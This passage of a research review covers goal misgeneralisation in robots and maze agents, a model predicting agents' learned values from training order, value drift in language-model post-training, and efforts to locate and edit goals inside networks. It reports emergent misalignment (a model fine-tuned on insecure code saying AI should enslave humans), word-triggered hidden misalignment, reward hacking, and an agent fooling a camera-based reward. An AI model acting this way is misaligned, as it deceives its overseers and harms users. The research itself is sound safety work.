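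A familiar scene can also override an instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to do new tasks in simulated scenes where they had learned other ones. The new tasks were possible in those scenes. They also tested the models on their usual tasks without instructions.

| Model | Usual task, with instruction | Usual task, no instruction | New instruction: completes the new task | New instruction: completes the old task |
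|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

On the standard benchmark, all three models appear to follow instructions almost perfectly. OpenVLA-OFT could do more than two thirds of the tasks without an instruction, because the scene showed which task to do. When asked to do something new, it usually did the old task competently instead.

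Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one set of scenes and repeated the same instructions. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so the old object had been distracting the robots from tasks they could do. But they still failed 60% of the time without it, so some of the poor results in the table must come from a lack of skill.

Models trained on identical demonstrations can behave very differently. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) paired each of two tasks with its own camera angle, then swapped the angles. They counted how often the gripper first closed nearer to the object that matched the angle than to the one in the instruction. This happened 99% of the time for π0 and 100% for π0.5. It never happened for SmolVLA, a much smaller model, but SmolVLA completed the instructed task only 10% of the time, so it hadn't reliably learned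 to follow instructions either. Replacing the pretrained network inside SmolVLA with an earlier version raised the rate from 0 to 45%. Scores on general tests of vision and language didn't predict which networks would be robust.

On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired a green cup with one target and a purple cup with another during training. When they swapped the colours, SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task. When a blue towel in the background had also appeared with the purple cup in training, SmolVLA attempted the wrong task in 27.5% of swapped trials, and the version with the older network did so in all of them. These figures come from one trained model per condition. The study's purpose was to test a training method as a remedy for such shortcuts.

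In the most recent test, *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026), the model OpenVLA was told not to do a particular task, such as putting the bowl on the stove. The test used a single simulated scene with ten possible tasks, so only the wording of the instruction indicated which task to do. OpenVLA did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%), about as often as it succeeded when asked to do a task (78%).

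In the other 25 runs with a prohibition, the robot stalled without completing any task. We shouldn't count that as obedience, because it also stalled in 22% of runs with ordinary instructions. None of the ten instructions in its training data contained a "not", so a model could have imitated the demonstrations perfectly by picking out the object and the place and ignoring the rest of the instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan call this an embodied case of goal misgeneralisation. It could equally be called a failure to understand negation, and the robot's behaviour alone doesn't show which description is right.

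The researchers also changed the instruction while the robot was moving. It followed the new instruction in 35% of 285 runs. In most of the rest it stalled, and in 23 runs it completed some other task. The result depended heavily on the pair of tasks. The robot switched in all 24 runs for one pair and in none for another.

### Diamonds, detours and the limits of watching

A small experiment in Minecraft shows how hard it can be to infer an agent's goal from its choices. OpenAI had trained an agent that could, at its best, make a diamond pickaxe from scratch in about four minutes. This normally involves punching trees for wood, making simple tools, and digging for stone, iron and finally diamonds. By 2022, Karolis Ramanauskas had tried starting the agent with a full stack of diamonds. It began punching trees and making basic tools instead of making as many diamond pickaxes as it could.

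Supporters of shard theory liked this result, since they expect agents to value many of the steps that led to reward in training. But they also pointed out two confounds. The agent had received smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including making tools. It was also not very capable, and may have been confused. Also, only the unnecessary tools count as evidence, since an agent that wanted nothing but diamond pickaxes would still have to punch a tree to get wood for the sticks and crafting table.

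The same researchers suggested a more informative test, which places two things the agent might value in different directions and varies how far away each one is. If the agent takes a long detour for a key when there is an unlocked route to a chest beside it, it must value the key itself to some degree. If it never takes a detour for an object, it probably doesn't value that object. The 2022 experiments mostly recorded which way an agent went, not how much it would give up to go there.

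A sceptic might reply that such agents have no goals to measure. Perhaps the CoinRun agent only follows rules like "if there is a gap ahead, jump", without planning, and a system that really plans would behave differently. The definition used by Shah and colleagues avoids this objection because it requires only that the behaviour fit some goal, not that the network represent one. That is enough to say that an agent failed competently, but it is less helpful for predicting what the agent will do next, and it gives little reason to assume that a more capable agent would fail the same way.

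Each test can also only distinguish between goals that researchers thought of. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fitted the CoinRun agent until someone made the wall permeable, and there may be other descriptions that nobody has tried to separate. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) addresses this problem for agents guided by a model of the world. It derives bounds on how such an agent will behave in a new environment, which set a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behaviour alone.

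These experiments also don't show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to fail. They suggest that researchers vary features that were fixed in training and count how many matter.

In the CoinRun, maze and grid experiments, the game program computed the reward from the true state, so every reward was correct. The experiments show that an agent can learn a proxy from correct rewards, but not what it would learn if the reward depended on a camera image and the object and its image had always appeared together. A direct test would train an agent on such a reward with no opportunity to tamper, then offer it a choice between a real coin out of the camera's view and a picture of a coin in front of the lens.

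The first experiments showed that goals can misgeneralise, and some researchers have since studied which goal a given course of training will produce. For instance, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained on one goal object or on two in succession, and measures how often they choose each object when a new environment contains both.

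## Predicting learned values from the training schedule

One question in shard theory is how an agent's reward schedule relates to the values it ends up with. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) partly answers this for agents in small mazes, using a simple model that predicts the choices of nearly 300 agents from their training schedules alone.

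### Two objects in a maze

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent receives an image of the maze and earns reward for reaching a particular object. In training, the objects are red, blue or black crosses, pluses, diamonds or rings. An agent might learn to reach red crosses, for example, which is consistent with valuing either red objects or crosses.

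One group of agents trained on a single goal for 3 million steps. A second group did the same, then trained on another goal for 3 million more steps, keeping the same networks. Together, the two groups contained 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also held a distractor, an object that earned no reward. All 298 agents used the same kind of image-processing network, with 4.8 million parameters.

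After training, each agent entered new mazes with two objects. The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, circles and hollow diamonds. This made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Brown and Young ran each agent for 100 episodes on every pair and recorded how often it reached the first object, the second or neither.

They summarised the results with Elo scores, the system that chess federations use to rank players. If V_A and V_B are the scores of two objects, the agent should choose A over B with probability

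```
P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))
```

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance. Reaching neither object counts as a competitor with a score of 0, so a negative score means the agent usually ignores the object.

No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses. To check whether the agents' choices were consistent enough for scores to fit, Brown and Young calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.7% of these held-out pairs. The choices are therefore consistent enough to call preferences, whether or not the agents plan.

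### What remains of the first goal

Shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did, unlike in the earlier experiments with the yellow gem. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred cross-shaped objects to red ones. But an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly interested in diamonds. Of the training colours, black influenced later choices the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

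Values learned in the first training stage tended to persist through the second. One agent learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses. At the end of training it went for crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward for 3 million steps. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents by comparing them with agents whose schedules differed only in the feature of interest.

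If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage mostly strengthened the agent's preference for that feature. For example, an agent that trained first on a red object that wasn't a cross, and then on red crosses, came to value red more than before. But it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. It could already find the new goal by going to red things, so it had little reward to gain from a preference for crosses. In some schedules like this, performance didn't drop when the goal changed.

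Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A dog that has learned that a light signals food will learn little about a bell that later sounds with the light. The standard mathematical account of blocking, the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, closely resembles Brown and Young's model.

Because of blocking, the order of training matters. Reversing the order of two goals often changed which features the agent valued at the end if the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect if they didn't. Agents that encountered a wider variety of features in training also pursued a wider range of objects, though most agents ignored most objects.

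### Ten numbers instead of 4.8 million

Brown and Young's model replaces the agent's network with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. They call the method latent policy gradients because it simulates policy-gradient training on these hidden, or latent, numbers.

The model describes an object by a list φ that contains a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. The agent's value for the object is

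```
v = φ · S w
```

S is a 10-by-10 matrix called the saliency matrix. Multiplying w by S gives a value for each feature, and φ selects which of these values to add, so the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of a cross. S determines how fast each feature gains value in training and how much training on one feature changes the value of another.

With one object in the maze, the chance that the agent reaches it is

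```
P(goal) = e^v / (1 + e^v)
```

The 1 stands for reaching nothing. A second object would add its own term to the denominator.

To simulate a training stage, the model repeatedly adjusts w in whichever direction most quickly increases

```
J = P(goal) + τ · h(P(goal))
```

The function h is the entropy, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail. Multiplied by the constant τ, it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The real agents weren't perfectly reliable either. Any second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.

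Some calculus gives the direction of each adjustment when there is no distractor:

```
(1 − τv) · P(goal) · (1 − P(goal)) · Sᵀφ
```

Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so all the adjustments in a stage point along the same line. They stop when v reaches 1/τ. This makes it possible to skip the simulation and calculate the result of a full training stage in one step:

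```
w_new = w + [ (1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] · Sᵀφ
```

The numerator is the target, 1/τ, minus the goal's current value. The denominator, the squared length of Sᵀφ, scales the step so that the new value equals the target.

Geometrically, the formula describes a projection. The settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in w's ten dimensions, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. Each stage therefore makes the smallest change to w that gives the new goal enough value, and leaves the rest of what the agent learned earlier in place.

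### Red cross, black cross

A small example with only four features (red, black, cross and diamond) reproduces most of the findings. Let S be the identity matrix, so that all features are equally salient and don't affect one another. All values start at 0, and the target value is 2.

A red cross has φ = (1, 0, 1, 0). Its value starts at 0, which is 2 too low, and the squared length of φ is also 2, so the update adds 1 to red and 1 to cross. If the agent then trains on black crosses, the cross feature already contributes 1. The value is then only 1 too low, so black and cross gain 0.5 each.

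| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Black cross | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the second row, red is still worth 1 although the second stage never rewarded it, which illustrates persistence. Cross has risen from 1 to 1.5 because both goals were crosses. Black is worth 0.5, rather than the 1 it would have been worth if the agent had trained on black crosses from the start, because the cross feature partly blocked it.

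After the first schedule, a red diamond is worth 1 and a black diamond is worth 0.5. If the agent is offered both, the model predicts that it will reach the red one 51% of the time, the black one 31% of the time, and neither 19% of the time. After the reverse schedule, the percentages for red and black are swapped. The two agents trained on the same goals for the same length of time, but they have opposite preferences.

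When the two goals share no features, such as a red cross and a black diamond, each training stage adds 1 to each of its goal's two features, and the order of the stages makes no difference. This also matches the experiment.

The example leaves out saliency. Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value, 57 numbers in total, to the choices of all the agents together. The diagonal of the matrix SSᵀ shows how strongly each feature drives what an agent learns.

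| Feature | Cross | Ring | Plus | Blue | Red | Diamond | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 8.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

If the learned values start at zero, these numbers and the interactions between features imply that training on red crosses gives the cross shape about twice as much value as red. Training on red diamonds gives red about 1.3 times as much value as the diamond shape. These results match the two agents described earlier and explain why shape usually, but not always, gains more value than color.

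The other entries of SSᵀ describe spillover. Training on diamonds lowers the value of rings and raises the value of circles, perhaps because diamonds and circles look alike in such small images. No agent had seen circles in training.

### How good are the predictions?

Brown and Young compared their model with four alternatives: one that trains on both goals at once instead of in stages, one that uses only the last stage, one without spillover between features, and one that adds values for combinations of features. The table gives each model's average error, measured by how far its predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices.

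| Model | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores order | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds combinations of features | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No spillover | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
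| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Estimating the feature values directly from each agent's own choices, rather than predicting them, would still leave an error of 0.125. The full model closes 89% of the gap between guessing and that limit, while the version that considers only the last stage closes 67%, so the earlier stages clearly matter. The results in the third column are the most impressive because the model behind them had never been fitted to an agent with two goals.

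But the version that ignores order gets 88% of the way, so the worked example makes order look more important than it was in practice. Order may have mattered less partly because it should affect only goals that share a feature. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet capture the effects of order properly. Ignoring order makes a bigger difference when the model has to extrapolate from one stage to two.

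Across all agents, the model correctly identified the object the agent preferred in 87.7% of pairs with a clear difference. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers the figure to 79.0%, so some of the model's success comes from predicting which objects an agent will ignore.

The experiment covers one network design, one learning algorithm and one simple world. Each schedule was run with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can determine which of two objects an agent pursues. Brown and Young reply that using so many similar schedules serves much the same purpose as repeating each one, which is reasonable for the averages but not for any individual agent. Early values could also persist because networks become less able to learn as training goes on, which is a known problem. The model would then describe this effect without explaining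 it.

No one has checked what the model implies for longer schedules. In the worked example, a red cross is worth 2.5 after the second stage, above the target of 2. A third stage on red crosses would therefore lower the value of red and of crosses, which would be strange, since the agent is rewarded for reaching them.

All the rewards in these mazes were correct, but we can also apply the simple version of the model to the apricot robot. Suppose its network has one feature for a real apricot and another for an image of an apricot. If every reward comes from a real apricot in clear view, training gives each feature a value of 1, so the robot places some value on photographs of apricots. Now suppose someone first checks the plate by hand and rewards the robot for apricots served with the lens covered. The apricot feature then reaches 2 by itself. When the designers switch to the camera, that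 feature already predicts the full reward, so the image feature stays at 0.

In the opposite order, the image feature gets a value of 1 in the first stage and keeps it, so it may help to use the most trustworthy rewards first. But if the robot ever holds up a photograph and gets a reward for it, the image has a shortfall of 2, and further training of this kind would raise its value to 2 as well.

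### Do language models keep their first values?

Developers train language models in stages too. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation or reinforcement learning adjusts it towards answers that people or programs rate highly.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed small Llama and Qwen models through the later stages of training, using 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations raised one model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. When the same model trained on a synthetic dataset instead, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Later preference optimisation on a standard dataset had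 less effect, mostly changing the probabilities by 0.2 or less, although one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

This seems to have different causes from the similar persistence in the mazes. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differ mainly in style, so they contain little information about values. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the two answers took opposite sides. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs, raised support for immigration by 0.53 in a model that already leaned that way. When the data favoured opposition, the model moved only partway towards it. Even on this dataset, PPO, a reinforcement learning method, changed almost nothing, probably because it penalised the model for departing from its fine-tuned version. The maze agents also trained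 with PPO, but without this penalty, so their early values must have persisted for a different reason.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer counterpart to the maze experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used survey questions that majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently, and varied each group's share of the training data. Eleven versions of a Llama model first gave answers ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought all of them back to an even split, but DPO on balanced data left them close to their starting points. With some schedules that included GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, no mixture of data could restore the balance in some versions.

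Models that gave similar answers could still respond differently to further training. Some models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training had leaned Republican after the first. Fine-tuning these models on the opposing answers flipped 83% of their Democratic answers, compared with 28% for models that had leaned Democratic from the start.

The order of the methods also mattered. Every schedule made the models' opinions more lopsided than the data, but the effect was weakest when GRPO came after DPO and much stronger when DPO came after GRPO. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a general reason for such effects. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs, so an earlier stage changes the data that a later reinforcement learning stage trains on.

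Training order can also make no difference, as with the maze goals that shared no features. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) describes a model that learned question answering and summarising in separate stages. Reversing the order changed its scores by at most 0.2 points, because each stage adjusted its own set of parameters. The same explanation should apply to values, although these were skills.

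Later training data sometimes has more influence than earlier data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave a small model two extra blocks of pretraining text, varying the order. One block came from ordinary web pages, and the other was safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. All the models then went through identical fine-tuning and DPO, which made them refuse fewer harmful requests. On three benchmarks, the refusal rate fell by an average of 21 percentage points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first.

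The protection almost disappeared when a block of the same size followed a much longer pretraining, so the relative amount of training matters as well as its timing. Models with the safety text also refused harmless requests more often. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites related work by Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour but that behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. Whether early values persist in a language model can therefore depend more on the method, the amount of training or any penalty for change than on which stage came first.

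### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training a maze agent on diamonds also made it value circles. In language models, the spillover can be much larger and harder to foresee.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. The answers contained security holes and had no comments or explanations. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans, or that someone tired of their husband might hire a hitman. This happened 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

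Training on secure code didn't cause broad misalignment, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative comparison, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. That model didn't become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intention the model attributes to the assistant in the examples, and not just on the code.

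This is a serious difficulty for extending latent policy gradients to language models. In the mazes, Brown and Young knew in advance that the relevant features were colours and shapes. Someone who described the programming examples by the feature "insecure code" would have made the same prediction for both datasets and been wrong about one of them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports a preregistered survey in which experts also failed to predict the effect. It also finds that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for a network than learning only the narrow task, which is broadly similar to the idea that some features gain value faster than others.

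Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve any particular goal. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence about how the effects of training spread than about which goals a model has learned.

Earlier stages of training seem to offer some protection. After training on the insecure code, a model that had only been pretrained gave misaligned answers more often than a version that had also been trained to follow instructions and behave well. The comparison is rough, because the pretrained model answered everything in code and the researchers had trouble separating insecure code from misaligned content. But they cite other work that also found stronger effects in models without safety training.

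In another experiment that Betley and colleagues mention, examples of reward hacking were also enough to produce emergent misalignment. Training a model on an observation-based reward that it can fool might therefore make it misaligned in other ways, besides teaching it to fool that reward.

It is less clear how well later training can undo this. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which fairly few harmless examples, even from an unrelated field, notably reduced the misalignment. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that such repairs don't carry over to situations unlike a chat. Both could be true if the tests in the first study were mostly conversations. Betley's group also produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular word, and a developer checking a repair could easily miss this kind of misalignment.

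In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues report the closest equivalent for language models to the table of spillovers in the mazes. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. For each of 49 of these values, they trained a separate copy of each of four models, then measured how far each copy's behaviour shifted on all 66.

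Predictions based on how similar two values sound when described in words had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual shifts. The best predictions had a correlation of 0.45 and came from comparing the network's internal activity, or its response to training, on answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it. No measure that treats the influence between two values as equal in both directions could have exceeded about 0.89, so much of the spillover remains unpredicted. Each copy learned only one value, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a sequence of values.

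## Looking for goals inside trained agents

The ten numbers that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents predict what an agent will choose, but they don't correspond to any known part of its network. Other researchers have examined networks directly, hoping to find the part that makes an agent head for one thing rather than another. If they found it, they might be able to predict what the agent will do in untested situations, or redirect it without retraining.

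### What an agent's choices leave open

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the limits of watching an agent with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. We know its goal is the best average outcome, and it has learned exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. Results also depend on blood pressure and on traits that nobody measures. The AI gets a new group of patients, who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the world fit every record of the ordinary patients but make different predictions about the new group.

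| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI guided by the first model will give the new patients treatment B, and one guided by the second will give them A. The AI's earlier behaviour doesn't show which model it has. If we also didn't know its goal, an unexpected choice could come from an unusual goal or an unusual belief.

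It could also come from a lack of skill, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids written as text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the positions of the agent and the goal from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, and the model's moves broadly fitted it. Such a map helps distinguish a model that is heading for the wrong place from one that is mistaken about where things are.

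The model was also biased towards keys. In grids with a key but no door to unlock, it picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves in these grids, but 75% of them were towards the key.

A probe can show that a network contains some information without showing that the network uses it. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a stricter test: find the part of the agent that determines its goal, then edit that part so that the agent pursues a different one. Ideally, researchers would train an agent to collect red and blue keys, then edit it to collect purple ones. The author trained a small agent that switched quickly between two key colours, which suggests that its network reuses some structure for both, but hadn't yet searched for the goal itself.

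### The mouse and the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through a maze to cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives one 64-by-64 image at a time, with no memory of earlier images. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top right, and occasionally does neither.

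Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point, which they call the decision square. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model with three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese if

- the cheese was close to the top right-hand corner in a straight line,
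- the cheese was few steps from the decision square, or
- the cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line.

The distance to the corner matters most. Without it, the model's accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. In one maze from the team's first write-up, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner.

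If an agent pursued only discounted reward, its choice would depend on how many steps away the cheese was, not on how close it looked, as measured by straight-line distance from the decision square. Turner had used shard theory to predict that visual closeness would matter as well. The evidence for this is fairly thin. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, visual closeness had no effect in three and the opposite effect in a fourth.

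### Eleven channels and one edited number

About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel has 16 by 16 numbers, called activations, for a total of 32,768. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found 11 channels whose high values moved with it. Channel 55, for instance, has positive activations where the cheese is and mostly negative ones elsewhere.

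To test whether these channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The channels therefore mostly carry information about where the cheese is, but also carry other information. The contrast was smaller for the change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves, averaged over every square in 30 mazes, which was 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with it in the same place.

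The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at a point of their choosing. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this works, they took the shortest path to the chosen square and combined the probabilities p of the n moves along it:

```
score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)
```

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

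These scores are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive after some wrong turns. The edit works less well the further the target is from the usual route between the bottom left, where the mouse starts, and the top right. In the comments on the first write-up, one of the researchers guessed that edits would succeed about 50% of the time for targets in the top left of a large maze and 14% for targets in the bottom right.

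Another method changes many activations at once. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations at the starting square with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it from the activations at every later step made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, while adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top right-hand corner. Adding that one drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did nothing. Both changes can be applied together, making the mouse less interested in the cheese and more drawn to the corner.

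### Does channel 55 contain a goal?

One reader of the first write-up asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that a motivation in a network is a set of computations that draws the agent towards a place that tracks the cheese, so changing the mouse's "belief" about the cheese's location also changes its motivation. The reader answered that changing a belief wouldn't give reliable control over a cleverer agent, because the same belief could lead to many different plans. Turner agreed and said the work was meant mainly to show how learned motivations are structured.

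It seems important to distinguish changing an agent's beliefs from changing its goals. If somebody convinces you that your keys are in the kitchen, you go to the kitchen, but you still want the same thing. Similarly, subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Both results suggest that subtracting the vector mostly hides cheese in one place. To change the goal, an edit would have to leave the mouse's information about the cheese intact and still send the mouse somewhere else. The corner vector comes closer to this, since the cheese stays visible but the mouse heads more strongly for the corner.

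### Keys in a fixed order

A mouse with only one kind of object to find doesn't need to represent which object it is after. The agent in Heist, another maze game, does need to, because it has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. Researchers trained a smaller image-processing network on Heist and expected to find separate channels for the different objects.

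Instead, they found that the same channels respond to all four objects, at different strengths. They put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded each channel's average activation as the agent approached. The four curves rose and fell together but at different heights, with average correlations above 0.93 in the two layers they compared.

This suggested a crude way to redirect the agent by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The researchers tried it in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Without any change, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 throughout one layer, it went to the green key 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key 52% of the time. It could still find its way around in both cases.

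The activations seem to track places more than objects. Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant therefore makes the start of the game resemble a later stage, when the blue key would already be gone. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads to the red key, and the researchers couldn't predict which number would lead to which object.

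Setting the activations for three arms of the cross to zero gave firmer evidence. The agent then went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. With the objects shuffled, it still avoided those three arms, whatever was in them. So this edit controls where the agent goes, but not which object it looks for. Most of the detailed results come from one saved version of one network.

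### Reflexes in a survival game

In June 2025, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* described a search for goals in an agent trained in a richer world, Craftax. In this two-dimensional game, which is similar to Minecraft, an agent earns rewards for many achievements, such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so the author hoped the agent would learn to plan ahead. The agent, a network with about 5 million parameters and a memory of past observations, was trained for a billion steps.

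The author first trained probes to predict four things from the agent's activations: its next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would make, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observation. For example, an agent that has no wood and is standing next to a tree is probably about to gather wood, which can be predicted from the observation alone. The author then used the directions found by the probes to alter the agent's activations, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals.

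The author concluded that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals. The failed edits are better evidence for this than the probes are. If the observation already shows what to do next, the two kinds of probe would tie even if the agent had an explicit goal. The probes were also linear, so they could have missed information stored in a more complicated form, as the map in Arghal and colleagues' language model was.

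Changing the agent's weights worked much better. The author trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. The author then copied only the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

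The penalty probably helped concentrate the changes in few weights, which makes the small numbers less surprising. But the weights weren't arbitrary, since retraining five times on the same task changed many of the same ones. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons also overlapped considerably. Agents that received the weights for two tasks mostly pursued both.

The author thinks the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and that the copied weights strengthen some of them. For example, the weights for gathering coal may strengthen a tendency to mine nearby coal. There was no sign of a general planning process that would work with any goal inserted into it. If the author is right, such an agent could only be redirected towards goals for which it had already learned reflexes. The author calls the evidence from the weights inconclusive, and suggests that agents built on language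 models may be easier to redirect because they have learned about so many possible goals from text.

### Several goals or many habits

Mini and colleagues describe their mouse as having several goals that depend on the context. Turner argues that no single goal fits. "Go to the top right-hand region" wouldn't earn full reward even in training, because the mouse would still have to find the cheese once it got there. The network seems to have learned this goal anyway, and it also seems to have learned to seek the cheese, more strongly in some mazes than in others. Turner takes this as evidence against the idea that training first selects the policies with the highest reward and then picks one of them. A commenter doubted that anyone holds this idea so strictly.

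*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, from July 2023, gives the best support for a more modest description. Its author examined the last layer of channels in the same network and found several that seem to push the mouse in a particular direction. High activation in channel 121 is associated with moving up, and high activation in channel 73 with moving right. In mazes like the training ones, these directions almost always led to the cheese. In other mazes, when channel 73 was highly active at the decision square, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was in that direction only 33% of the time.

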